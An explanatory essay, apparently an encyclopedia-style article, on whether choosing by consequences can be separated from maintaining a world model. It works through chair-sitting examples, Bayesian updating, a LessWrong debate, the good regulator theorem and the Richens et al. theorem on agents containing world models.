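# Whether choosing by consequences can be separated from building and revising a world model

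## Choosing by consequences and the world model it relies on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (usually a person, but possibly an organisation or a machine) should choose among options without being sure how they will turn out. The standard advice is to consider the possible consequences of each option, how likely each consequence is and how good it would be, and then choose the option that does best on balance. Following this advice requires some account of what leads to what. Philosophers usually treat that account as part of the agent's beliefs. Engineers call it a model, and machine learning researchers now call it a world model.

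The agent, or somebody acting for it, has to build a world model, correct it as evidence comes in and sometimes replace its basic categories. Writers in decision theory, control theory, epistemology and machine learning have asked whether this work is part of choosing by consequences or a separate, theoretical task whose results the agent merely uses when choosing. They do not always mean the same thing by the question.

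### A way of deciding, and a moral theory of the same name

Consequentialist choice means choosing among options by comparing the outcomes the agent expects from each. Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, quotes the economist Peter Hammond, who in 1988 called it "an almost unquestioned hypothesis of modern normative decision theory" that the value of an act lies in its consequences. Hammond pointed to Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* gave the theory its best-known form. Savage defined an act as a function from states of the world to consequences, so an act is evaluated only by what it would bring about in each possible state.

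Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes choosing by consequences as a set of abilities. The agent must predict or guess the outcomes of different actions, rank outcomes from low to high, search for actions that lead to high-ranking outcomes, and output those actions. For example, people go to the airport because they predict that they will then be in Oxford tomorrow, not because they like airports. Prediction is the first ability listed, but the list does not include how the agent arrives at its predictions.

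Choosing by consequences does not commit an agent to the moral theory called consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines that theory as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. Its classic version, utilitarianism, adds further claims, including that pleasure is the only intrinsic good and that everyone's pleasure counts. A burglar who picks the house least likely to have an alarm is choosing by consequences but need not accept any of these claims. A person with strict views about lying may also be choosing by consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes how one can write "and I told a lie" into every outcome of a dishonest act and rank the outcomes accordingly, though absolute prohibitions remain hard to fit in once every act has some small chance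 of breaking them.

On one version of consequentialism, an act is right or wrong according to its actual consequences, whether or not anybody could have foreseen them. An act can then be right or wrong without anyone having a world model. But someone choosing by consequences seems to need one, because at the moment of choice the consequences have not happened yet.

How much the model has to cover depends on what the agent counts as a consequence. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, Perea (2025) follows Hammond in letting consequences include anything the decision maker cares about, and gives the example of a quarrel with a friend, Barbara. You have decided to leave the room and are wondering whether to slam the door. You would slam it if you thought Barbara would have shouted at you had you stayed. If consequences include only what people actually do, your preference is not consequentialist.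 If they also include the shouting that would have happened had you stayed, your preference is consequentialist, but your world model must then cover an event that will never happen given your choice to leave.

### What a world model is

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) reports that it is applied to video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict the effects of actions, or observations and actions together. Zhu defines it broadly, as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Work on robots tends to use stricter definitions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines a world model as a model that predicts how the task-relevant aspects of an agent's environment may develop, given the history of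 the agent's interactions with it and, optionally, a sequence of possible actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires three components: the environment's hidden state, how that state produces observations, and how actions change it.

None of these definitions requires a complete copy of reality, and realism alone is not enough. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* distinguishes among predictions that look plausible, predictions that respond correctly to the robot's actions, and predictions that measurably improve decisions or learning. A model can produce a convincing video of a robot arm lifting a cup and still be wrong about what happens when the arm moves left.

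The widest definition of a world model is the most useful for the question of separation. It covers whatever an agent uses to estimate how likely each outcome is given each option, such as a neural network, an actuary's table or a hunch. It also leaves open whether world models are tied to choice, which is part of what is in dispute. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists usefulness for decisions among the properties that distinguish a world model from other predictive models, which is sensible for sorting a literature but makes that tie true by definition.

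### Expected utility

The usual way to combine a world model with an agent's aims is expected utility, the average of an option's outcome values, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σₒ Pₐ(o) · U(o)

Here *a* is an option, or act, and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. U(o), the utility of *o*, is a number that measures how good the agent takes that outcome to be. Pₐ(o) is the probability of *o* on the supposition that the agent does *a*. The sign Σₒ means that the products for all the outcomes are added together. The rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility. The world model supplies Pₐ, and the agent's aims supply U.

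An example about umbrellas in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows how much each part matters. The chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it 0.4 × 10 = 4, so take it. Now change the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8. Their order is the same and so is the forecast, yet taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The sizes of the gaps between utilities count, and not just their ranking. (The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.)

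In the formula, then, belief and desire are separate factors of a product. Savage distinguished them sharply, with states of the world as the objects of belief and outcomes as the objects of desire. In the rival theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, propositions are the objects of both, and the agent's own acts are propositions too. The theorists also disagree over Pₐ. Jeffrey reads it as the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the news that one has done *a*, while causal decision theorists want the probability that doing *a* would bring the outcome about. These can differ when the act is evidence about a state of the world that it does not influence, for instance when somebody has predicted the choice and arranged the prizes based on that prediction.

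### The chair

Take somebody in front of an unfamiliar wooden chair, a case that also turns up in a forum exchange on this very question under the LessWrong post *where do you get your capabilities from*. Sitting is worth 10 if the chair holds and −100 if it breaks. Standing is worth 0. Write *p* for the probability that the chair breaks if the person sits. Then

EU(sit) = 10 · (1 − p) − 100 · p = 10 − 110p

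This is above zero, so sitting beats standing, when *p* is below 1/11, or about 0.091. At *p* = 0.05, sitting is worth 4.5. At *p* = 0.2, it is worth −12, even though the chair will probably hold. The chooser therefore needs the probability, not just a best guess about whether the chair will hold.

The utilities alone set the threshold. For a person with a bad hip, to whom a fall is worth −1,000, sitting is worth 10 − 1,010*p* and the threshold drops to 1/101, just under 0.01. That person should stay standing at *p* = 0.05, even though they have the same world model as the first person.

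### Four jobs of upkeep

Where does 0.05 come from? Suppose the sitter considers two hypotheses. Either a leg has a crack, in which case the chair breaks half the time, or the legs are sound and it never breaks. The sitter gives the crack a probability of 0.1, and 0.1 × 0.5 is 0.05. Then the sitter presses on the seat and it creaks. The standard rule for changing probabilities in response to evidence is Bayes' rule:

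P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

In this formula, *h* is a hypothesis and *e* is the evidence. P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in. P(e | h) is the probability of getting that evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(e) is the average probability of the evidence across all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. The result, P(h | e), is the new probability of the hypothesis.

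Suppose a cracked chair creaks 80% of the time and a sound one 20%. Before the person presses on the chair, there are four possibilities: cracked and creaking (0.08), cracked and silent (0.02), sound and creaking (0.18), and sound and silent (0.72). A creak rules out the two silent possibilities. The other two add up to 0.26, so the person divides each by 0.26 to make the total 1, which keeps their ratio at 4 to 9. The probability of a crack is now 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. If the creak matters only as a sign of a crack, the chance of a break is now about 0.15, sitting is worth about −6.9, and the person should stand.

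That episode involves four jobs, which together make up model upkeep. One is choosing the variables and hypotheses. Somebody decided that the condition of the legs mattered, and left out the glue and the possibility that the chair is a stage prop built to collapse. A model's hypothesis set contains the ways the world might be to which the model gives some probability. Bayes' rule moves probability around inside that set but never adds a member, which matters when the set omits the truth (misspecification) or when nobody has thought of the truth (unawareness).

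The hypotheses also need starting probabilities, which the rule does not supply either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a field worker who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Depending on the priors, the laws of probability and Bayes' rule may make it more or less likely that the next raven is black. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also want it to be free from bias. Many objective Bayesians take this to mean spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. In the chair example, a crude even split gives the crack a probability of 0.5 and a break 0.25, so the person stands up without pressing on anything.

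Updating on evidence is the most mechanical of the jobs. Zhu describes two calculations that engineers alternate when the world changes between observations, as it does for a robot or a ship. They update the old probabilities using the model of how the last action changes things, then apply Bayes' rule to the new observation, without using utilities in either step.

Seeking evidence is different, because pressing on the seat is an action. It takes effort, and the sitter could have turned the chair over or asked the owner instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on decision theory treats the search for evidence as an act, worth doing if and only if looking first and then deciding has a higher expected utility than deciding at once. So a general claim about "upkeep" might be true of pressing on the seat but false of dividing by 0.26.

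### Four questions in one

"Can they be separated?" is ambiguous too, and it runs together at least four questions.

If acting on a habit that has worked counts as choosing by consequences, there may be no world model to maintain. Many people sit down on chairs without thinking about the legs, because sitting down has always worked. Arbital calls processes of this general kind pseudoconsequentialist, because they behave somewhat as if they picked actions for their results but contain no explicit forecast. Natural selection is one example, and a program that learned Pong by repeating whatever won last time may be another. A person who sits by habit does as well as one who calculates, as long as chairs break less than once in eleven sittings.

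Given a model, computational separation holds if the model can be estimated first and the action chosen afterwards with no loss of value. For example, a carpenter inspects the chair and writes *p* on a slip of paper, and a sitter compares that number with 1/11. For this decision, the sitter needs nothing else from the carpenter, and the carpenter doesn't need to know who will sit. If the carpenter can write only "safe" or "unsafe", the separation fails, because the right cutoff is different for the person with the bad hip.

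A third question is why the carpenter's probabilities should obey the usual laws. Separation of justification holds if the rules for revising a model can be defended without appeal to what makes choices good. One well-known defence does appeal to choice. A carpenter who gives 0.05 to the chair's breaking and 0.97 to its holding should be willing to pay $5 for a bet that returns $100 if it breaks and $97 for a bet that returns $100 if it holds. Buying both loses $2 whether or not the chair breaks. The other main defence appeals to truth. For any set of probabilities that breaks the laws, some other set would be closer to the facts whatever happened. A similar pair of defences exists for Bayes' rule, and the number on the slip is the same whichever defence is right.

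Finally, separation of standards holds if what makes one model better than another does not depend on the agent's aims. Suppose the chair's true chance of breaking is 0.08, and one carpenter writes 0.10 while another writes 0.005. The first estimate is much closer, but the ordinary sitter who reads it will stand and get 0, while the one who reads 0.005 will sit, for an expected 1.2. The person with the bad hip who reads 0.005 will also sit, for an expected −70.8. One response is that the second carpenter was merely lucky with the ordinary sitter, and that accuracy should remain the measure. Another is that a model exists to serve somebody. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes a similar tension in machine learning, between fidelity to what the sensors record and sufficiency for the decision at hand.

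People can combine answers to these questions in different ways. One person might hold that the slip of paper loses nothing, that the laws of probability ultimately rest on the losses from bad bets, and that the better carpenter is the more accurate one. Another might hold that the laws rest on truth alone, but that the better carpenter depends on sitters' needs. This second person might also hold that the slip is no longer enough once the same chair is available for use every day, because each sitting then also tests the chair. Both could agree that the habitual sitter has no model but disagree about whether the sitter is choosing.

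## The argument that choice uses a world model but does not maintain it

The carpenter who writes *p* on a slip of paper and the sitter who reads it may be the same person, thinking first about the legs of the chair and then about whether to sit. The exchange under *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, which tailcalled posted on LessWrong on 29 December 2022, contains a blunt defence of the view that these are two different activities. In the post, tailcalled asks how an AI system becomes able to do anything useful. One answer is consequentialism, or searching for an option that works. Tailcalled grants that this sounds like a tautology, since an option that works will work, but adds that the search needs a good map.

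A commenter replied that consequentialism has nothing to do with building a world model. Someone who expects a chair to break will stay standing, and someone who expects it to hold will sit down, but the chair may collapse even if the person expected it to hold. The commenter considered selecting and maintaining a world model a matter of theory or opinion, and argued that choosing by consequences only uses the model. On this view, that would be true even of an agent with unlimited computing power and a complete model of itself.

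Tailcalled mostly agreed, with two reservations. Engineers sometimes build curiosity into a system by rewarding it for reaching situations that its model predicts badly, and anyone who maximises expected utility has some incentive to reduce uncertainty about things that matter. Tailcalled still expected that people would need to think separately about how to learn good world models.

### The premises

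The commenter's argument is spread over many replies. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Choosing by consequences means generating some options, scoring each with the world model, and picking one by its score.
2. Doing this leaves the world model as it was.
3. When feedback arrives, a fixed calculation changes the model, without any comparison of alternative changes.
4. An agent looking for its own mistakes must judge them by the model it already has.

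So maintaining the model is not a case of choosing by consequences. The remark about mistakes is meant to rule out the reply that an agent can treat "repair the model" as one more option and choose it when the model is bad.

The commenter coined the word "choosement" for generating, scoring and picking options, and wrote the process as a few lines of code. Tailcalled did not accept this as a definition, because there are other ways to search. For example, a person who solves an equation for the best price has searched among prices without trying any of them.

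### Does choosing leave the model alone?

Scoring the options uses the world model without revising it. Calculating the expected value of sitting in the chair, 10 − 110*p*, doesn't alter *p*, the probability that the chair collapses. Acting on the result can lead to a revision of *p*, because a person who sits down finds out whether the chair holds.

An act can also improve later choices without changing the model. The commenter imagined an agent with a fixed scoring rule that meets essentially the same situation twice. It will do the same thing both times unless some detail differs and the rule responds to it. Suppose the sitter chalks a cross on every chair that creaks and has a standing rule to avoid chalked chairs. The sitter's choices will get better as the crosses accumulate, although the rule never changes. The commenter thought this was a poor substitute for learning, because the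 memory is stored in the environment and somebody had to get the chalk rule right at the start. That seems fair, but the example also means that "the model" may be partly outside the agent's head, where ordinary acts can revise it.

### Does updating involve a choice?

The sitter had nothing to choose when dividing by 0.26 after hearing the creak. This is what the commenter meant by comparing feedback to a reflex.

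But picking the highest number on a list is a fixed calculation too. So is checking whether *p* is below 1/11. If a rule that delivers the best act without listing the alternatives counts as choosing by consequences, then the same courtesy should extend to rules that deliver the best model, and Bayes' rule can be written as one. Let Q be any candidate set of new probabilities for the hypotheses, and give it the score

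F(Q) = Σₕ Q(h) · ln P(e | h) − Σₕ Q(h) · ln [Q(h) / P(h)]

The first sum is higher when Q gives more probability to hypotheses that made the evidence likely. The second penalises moving Q away from the prior. Here ln is the natural logarithm. In the chair example, leaving the probability of a crack at 0.1 after the creak scores about −1.47, and raising it to 0.5 scores about −1.43. The highest possible score is about −1.35, at 4/13, or 0.31, which is also what Bayes' rule gives directly. So one can describe the same update as a reflex or as the choice of the highest-scoring option among all possible updates.

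Maintaining a world model can involve explicitly comparing candidates. An engineer may train five models, test each on data it has not seen, and keep the one with the smallest error. This procedure generates candidates, scores them and picks one, and the commenter accepted that feedback could work this way. The commenter also sketched a peculiar version in which the agent generates random changes to its model, works out which act each altered model would favour, and notes the utility that the model predicts for that act. The agent then keeps the change with the highest predicted utility if things have just gone well, or the lowest if they have gone badly.

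Suppose the candidate values for the chance that the chair breaks are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.3. The predicted utilities are 8.9, 4.5 and 0 (at 0.3 the person would stand). After one comfortable sitting the agent adopts 0.01, and it would have adopted one in a million if that had been a candidate. Bayes' rule, starting from a 0.1 probability of a crack, lowers the chance of a break from 0.05 to about 0.026, regardless of how pleasant the sitting was.

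The commenter's third premise is therefore false as a general claim about maintaining a world model. The engineer scores models by how well they fit the evidence, while the sketched agent scores them by how well it could expect to do if they were true, which is close to wishful thinking. A defender of separation can use this difference to replace the claim that updating involves no alternatives with the claim that maintaining a world model means scoring models by their fit.

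### Who finds the mistake?

Could an agent find the faults in its model by looking back over its choices? The commenter considered an agent that reviews its past and asks how wrong each choice was, taking the value of the best option minus the value of the option it took. If *a\** is the act it took, the result is

maxₐ EU(a) − EU(a*) = 0

every time, because it always took the option with the highest expected utility. Every choice looks perfect. The agent could use a different and better way of valuing options for the review, but then, the commenter asked, why wasn't it using that one when it acted?

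An obvious answer is that the person didn't yet have the updated probability when they chose. Suppose they sat down at *p* = 0.05 and learned only afterwards that the chair creaks. The choice was right given what they knew, but on the updated probability sitting was worth about 6.9 less than standing, and the review shows that loss. This answers the question, but most of the commenter's point still holds, because the creak and Bayes' rule corrected the model. Comparing the options again only showed how much worse sitting was under the corrected model.

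The commenter went further and claimed that what counts as wrong always comes from the world model. That overlooks errors of prediction. If one carpenter gives a chair a 0.05 chance of breaking and another gives it 0.40, they can't both be accurate. If the chair breaks, the evidence favours the second figure by eight to one. Neither carpenter's model produced the break, and anyone can use it as evidence without knowing what sitting is worth.

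Tailcalled pointed to curiosity systems that work on this principle. Engineers train several models to predict the same thing and treat disagreement among them as a sign that something is missing. The commenter asked, "What if you are wrong about what is wrong?" If both carpenters forgot about the glue, their agreement proves little. But errors that nobody has conceived of are a problem for all inquiry, and they don't show that the agent's existing model is the only check on its mistakes.

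In one of the last replies, tailcalled said that in these systems reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, finds the places where the map lacks information. Unsupervised learning, in which a program learns to predict one part of its data from another, then adds the information to the map. The commenter could have accepted nearly all of this, because choosing by consequences gets the system to the evidence and a predictive process does the updating.

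### A step, an agent or a training process

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "consequentialism" means. The commenter uses the word for the step in which an agent compares options and picks one. On that reading, the claim that consequentialism does not maintain the world model is secure but rather modest, since choosing also uses eyesight without maintaining it.

Tailcalled was sometimes describing the whole agent, and argued that a working consequentialist must either have perfect knowledge by magic or be able to observe the world and improve its knowledge. This is surely right, since an agent that never updates its model will eventually fail. But it doesn't follow that maintaining the model is a kind of choosing, just as a restaurant's need for vegetables doesn't make growing them a kind of cooking. The commenter objected, for a different reason, that "improving its knowledge"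 might mean only becoming better suited to one's surroundings, in which case the requirement amounts to the agent not being broken.

At other times the word refers to a process that shapes an agent over time. In the post, evolution counts as a consequentialist, though an inefficient one, with evolutionary history as its model of the future. So do classical reinforcement learning and gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its error. The commenter was surprised by how much this includes. An agent that changes its behaviour when in pain and carries on when it feels pleasure would qualify, even if it never considers an alternative.

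On this broadest reading, the separation thesis is false for much of modern AI. Engineers build learned world models by gradient descent, so if gradient descent counts as consequentialism, consequentialism routinely produces world models. Yet tailcalled mostly agreed that it does not. The post has the same tension, because it treats unsupervised prediction as a separate source of ability, useful because it builds a map, but ends by calling consequentialism the root of all capabilities.

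The claim that consequentialism is the root of all capabilities rests on two reasons. The first is that known sources of ability either borrow it from elsewhere, as a program does when it imitates human writing, or seem to be consequentialist. The second is based on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats the rest when averaged over all possible problems. An agent's abilities must therefore come from information about its particular environment. But a weather forecaster who only predicts, and never acts on the forecasts, also takes in such information. The theorems support the claim only if "consequentialism" includes learning to predict.

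Reinforcement learning doesn't settle the matter either, because its methods differ. Some programs adjust only their tendencies to act and have no explicit model that reward could improve. Others learn a model by predicting what comes next and then use it to plan, as the commenter describes. The commenter's view is harder to apply to systems in which reward also adjusts the model, so that they keep predictions that led to better results, whether or not those predictions were more accurate.

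### Theoretical and practical reason

The commenter's word "theoretical" goes back at least to Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle distinguished thinking that aims only at truth from thinking that aims at action. He wrote that only thought directed to an end moves anything, and that when such thought goes well, its truth agrees with right desire.

Aristotle's division does not quite fit the commenter's argument, however. He held that theoretical thinking concerns things that could not be otherwise, such as the truths of geometry, but the legs of a chair could be otherwise. He also held that practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars, because action deals with particulars. So much of what the carpenter knows might fall on the practical side.

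Elizabeth Anscombe made a distinction that fits the chair better. In *Intention* (1957), she described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the man has butter on his list and buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word corrects it. Later philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, whereas an agent tries to make the world fit an intention.

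The carpenter's 0.05 is like the detective's record in that, if it is wrong, the way to correct it is to change the number. Gluing the leg could also make 0.05 accurate, but that would be changing the world rather than revising the model. The intention to sit is like the shopping list. This difference gives a principled reason to treat updating and choosing as different activities, even when both consist of picking the highest-scoring item from a list.

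In *Change in View* (1986) and other work, Gilbert Harman distinguished theoretical from practical reasoning by what each changes. Theoretical reasoning modifies beliefs in the first instance, and practical reasoning modifies plans and intentions. Harman noted that only practical reasoning allows an arbitrary choice between equal options. Someone with two equally good routes home may pick either, and had better do so, but someone wondering which of two equally likely routes a friend took may not pick one and believe it. He also noted that a wish can be a reason for an intention but is not ordinarily a reason for a belief. Wanting to be at home is a reason to intend to go there, but wanting the friend to be safe is not an ordinary reason to believe that the friend is safe.

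Both tests give the result the commenter would want for dividing by 0.26. They don't cover everything involved in maintaining a world model, since pressing on the seat is itself an act. Harman also thought that people should avoid cluttering their minds with trivial beliefs, so their interests properly affect which questions they take up. On this view, theoretical reasoning determines only the answer to a question, once somebody has raised it and gathered the evidence. Some decision theorists would dispute even that, since they derive the rules of belief from rational choice, but they could still agree that the carpenter's number should match the chair.

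### Agents with limited minds

All this describes what reasoners ought to do, or what ideal ones would do. *Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that people's decisions don't divide cleanly into values, beliefs that an epistemology updates on new information, and an independent decision theory that uses both to guide action. Its example is politics, where people's first instinct is often to deny new evidence that threatens their values, or to examine it more harshly than they would welcome evidence, even when their critics are right.

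Examining unwelcome evidence more harshly can distort a person's beliefs without a single bad inference. Suppose someone reads 50 reports that favour a policy they like and 50 that count against it, and 15 reports on each side contain a serious flaw. The reader checks only the unwelcome reports, finds the 15 flawed ones, and rightly throws them out. That leaves 50 reports for the policy and 35 against, whereas a reader who checked both sides equally would have 35 on each. An ideal reasoner could correct for this without reading anything more, by expecting about 15 of the unchecked reports to be flawed as well. Most people do not make that correction, and would find it hard to estimate the number.

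A broader argument is that no agent with limited computing power can keep its values, model and decision rule completely separate. To update its model on the evidence alone, it would have to consider every possible model and adjust each one. Suppose a model of the chair has 30 features that are each present or absent. The agent could update 30 probabilities separately if the features were independent, but if any feature may affect any other, it has to consider 2³⁰ combinations, or just over a billion. With 300 features, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. A real agent has to leave out nearly all of them and rely on rules of thumb, which may depend on what it wants and what it has done before.

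This argument doesn't apply to the separation thesis as the commenter stated it, because the commenter allowed for infinite computing power. But assuming infinite computing power removes much of what makes real agents difficult to understand. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticises the leading theories of rational agency for similar assumptions. These theories place the agent outside its environment, connected to it by fixed channels, and require the agent to be larger than the environment. A person in front of a chair is inside the world and much smaller than it. The same brain estimates the risk and produces the desire to sit down, and it has less time for one task when it spends more on another.

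This shows that an actual agent may have no separate part that maintains its world model, and that we can't assume its beliefs will stay the same when its values change. It doesn't show that values should influence beliefs, since calling the political reader biased presupposes that the tally should not have depended on what the reader liked. Limits on computing are a harder problem for the argument, because an agent that can't consider everything must somehow decide what to consider, and it isn't obvious that its aims should play no part in that decision.

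People who want to keep choosing by consequences separate from revising a world model sometimes have to set up procedures to do it. Particle physicists, for example, often hide the value they are measuring from themselves until they have settled how to analyse the data, so that nobody can check an unwelcome number more carefully than a welcome one.

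## Whether competent choice requires a world model

Someone who sits down out of habit doesn't consult a model, unlike physicists who hide a measurement from themselves to protect their model from bias. The habit works well enough as long as chairs rarely break. If agents could generally get good results this way, they could choose competently without maintaining a model, and it would matter much less whether maintaining one is part of choosing.

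### Robots without maps

In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that machines could do without most of a world model. A typical robot of the time used its sensors to build a central description of the room, planned a route through that description, and then moved. The description was slow to build and went out of date whenever somebody moved a chair. Brooks proposed using the world as its own best model, so that a robot could check where the wall is instead of having to remember.

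Brooks's laboratory at MIT built a robot called Herbert that collected empty drink cans from desks. The arm's controller started the arm moving when the wheels stopped turning, without receiving any message that the robot had reached a can. The hand closed when something came between its fingers, whatever the arm was doing. The parts worked together because each reacted to the same world.

Nothing in Herbert compared outcomes, so it got good results without choosing by consequences. Its designers had done some of the predicting for it, because they knew that an object between the fingers would usually be a can. Brooks objected to a detailed central description, but was willing to allow partial models inside a robot. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation* (2020), which takes its title from his original paper, quotes his later remark that critics often misread the paper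 as a call to ban every kind of representation.

Herbert also had only one job. Anyone who wanted it to close windows instead of collecting cans would have had to rebuild it. So someone who thinks that competence requires a world model can concede that Herbert did its job without one, but claim that models become necessary as the range of goals grows.

### The good regulator theorem

An older and bolder claim is that even an agent with one job needs a model. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, published a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator here is anything that responds to a system so as to control an outcome, as a thermostat does. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it made the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

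H(Z) = −Σ P(z) · log P(z)

Here *z* ranges over the possible values of the outcome Z. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and rises as the outcome becomes harder to predict.

Their proof starts with a regulator that, in some state of the system, sometimes responds in one way and sometimes in another, with different outcomes. That regulator could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. The best regulators therefore produce a single outcome in each state. Some may still vary their responses without changing the outcome, but the simplest does not. Its response is a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby called such a function a model.

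The standard objection is that this is a very weak sense of "model". In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth points out that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state. A regulator that just copied the state to its output would count as a model of it. The regulator's output can even be the same for every state. Someone who always stands, whatever the condition of the chair, gets the same outcome every time and so achieves zero entropy. Someone who always chops the chair up for firewood also achieves zero entropy, which shows that a predictable outcome need not be a good one.

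The good regulator paper has been cited more than 1,700 times, according to the LessWrong post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, and readers still argue about what it proved. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) says the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

A more careful successor, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), treats each internal state of an agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can occur alongside it. On this reading, a thermostat whose switch is on believes that the room is in one of the states in which the switch would be on. The theorem states that an agent regulates its environment successfully if and only if it can be interpreted as having such beliefs, updating them in a roughly Bayesian way, and succeeding according to them. The interpretation may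 use a model that differs from the true environment, and a simpler interpretation might be more useful. The theorem shows how an observer may describe a thermostat, but not that the thermostat predicts anything.

### Reading probabilities from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can pursue many goals, anyone who knows how it would act can work out how its environment behaves.

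The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions available in each state. The probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and this dependence never changes. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. For this theorem, a world model is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

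A basic goal is to reach some state or take some action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. The agent may have to achieve several basic goals in order, and their number is the depth of the overall goal, *n*. Goals can also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, the agent's probability of achieving a goal is at least 80% of the best possible agent's. The theorem requires the agent to meet this standard for every goal up to depth *n*.

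The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on an outcome. For example, suppose a robot in a furniture workshop drops a sandbag on a chair, which collapses with probability 0.3 each time. After a collapse, the robot can rebuild the chair exactly as it was. Its goal is either to raise a green flag and then see at most *k* collapses in ten drops, or to raise a red flag and then see more than *k*. Once the flag is up, the robot can't influence the number of collapses, so its only real decision is which flag to raise.

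| *k* | Chance of at most *k* collapses | Chance of more than *k* | Better flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | Red |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Red |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Red |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Green |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Green |

An observer who doesn't know the probability of a collapse can estimate it by giving the robot these goals one after another and noting where it switches from red to green. A perfect robot switches at *k* = 3, which gives an estimate of 3 out of 10, or 0.3. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may raise the worse flag when the two chances are fairly close, so it might switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

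The error bound comes from asking how far the switch can be from the average number of collapses. If the robot switches at *k\**, it was still willing to bet on *k\** or more collapses just before. With a failure rate of δ, it would do this only if the chance of *k\** or more was at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). A standard inequality, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, limits the chance that a count lands *t* or more standard deviations above its average to 1/(1 + *t*²). Together these put *k\** at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations above the average, and the same argument works below it. Ten drops make a goal of depth 21, because the robot has to raise a flag, then get to each drop and see each result. In terms of depth, the bound is

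|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P̂ is the estimate. For a chair that collapses with probability 0.1, and a robot with δ = 0.2 at depth 101, this is √(0.18/80), or about 0.047. The observer would know that the chance of a collapse is roughly between 0.05 and 0.15. That is useful, but it doesn't settle whether the ordinary sitter, whose threshold is 1/11, should sit. For that, the bound would have to shrink to about 0.009, which takes goals more than 2,700 steps deep.

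The bound shrinks with depth for any failure rate below 1. A robot that achieved its goals only 5% as often as the best possible robot would give the same bound of 0.047 if it did so at depth 1,601. When the failure rate is small and the goals are deep, the error falls faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

Richens and colleagues compare the result with two familiar problems. In planning, one uses a model and a goal to work out what to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, one uses a model and an agent's behaviour to work out the agent's goal. Their procedure uses the goals and the behaviour to work out the model. Older theorems fit beliefs and desires to an agent's preferences, which could be done even for an agent acting at random, whereas the model estimated by this procedure has to be close to the real probabilities.

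### Short horizons and rare events

The theorem gives no useful bound for agents that can only pursue immediate goals, and a companion theorem shows that no other proof could give one. An agent that must hit a target with its next action only needs to know which action is most likely to hit it. If every action has the same chance, any choice is optimal, and an observer learns nothing about what that chance is. So knowing only that an agent is optimal at these goals doesn't limit what any of the probabilities could be.

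Some short-sighted choices still require probabilities. The ordinary sitter also looks only one step ahead, but can choose to stand, which has a certain result. Someone who thinks the chair has a 0.05 chance of breaking will sit if the harm from a fall is less than 190, and stand if it is more. An observer could vary the harm, find the point where the person switches from sitting to standing, and recover 0.05 from these one-step decisions. So the number of steps matters less than whether the agent's goals make its choices depend on the exact probability.

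Even agents with long-term goals may fail to learn about rare events. If the sandbag breaks the chair only once in a thousand drops, the error bound at depth 101 and δ = 0.2 is 0.005, five times the true probability. The robot could act as though the chair never broke and still meet the required standard. This is reasonable for goals that an agent either achieves or fails to achieve, but the theorem gives no extra weight to rare events that would be catastrophic.

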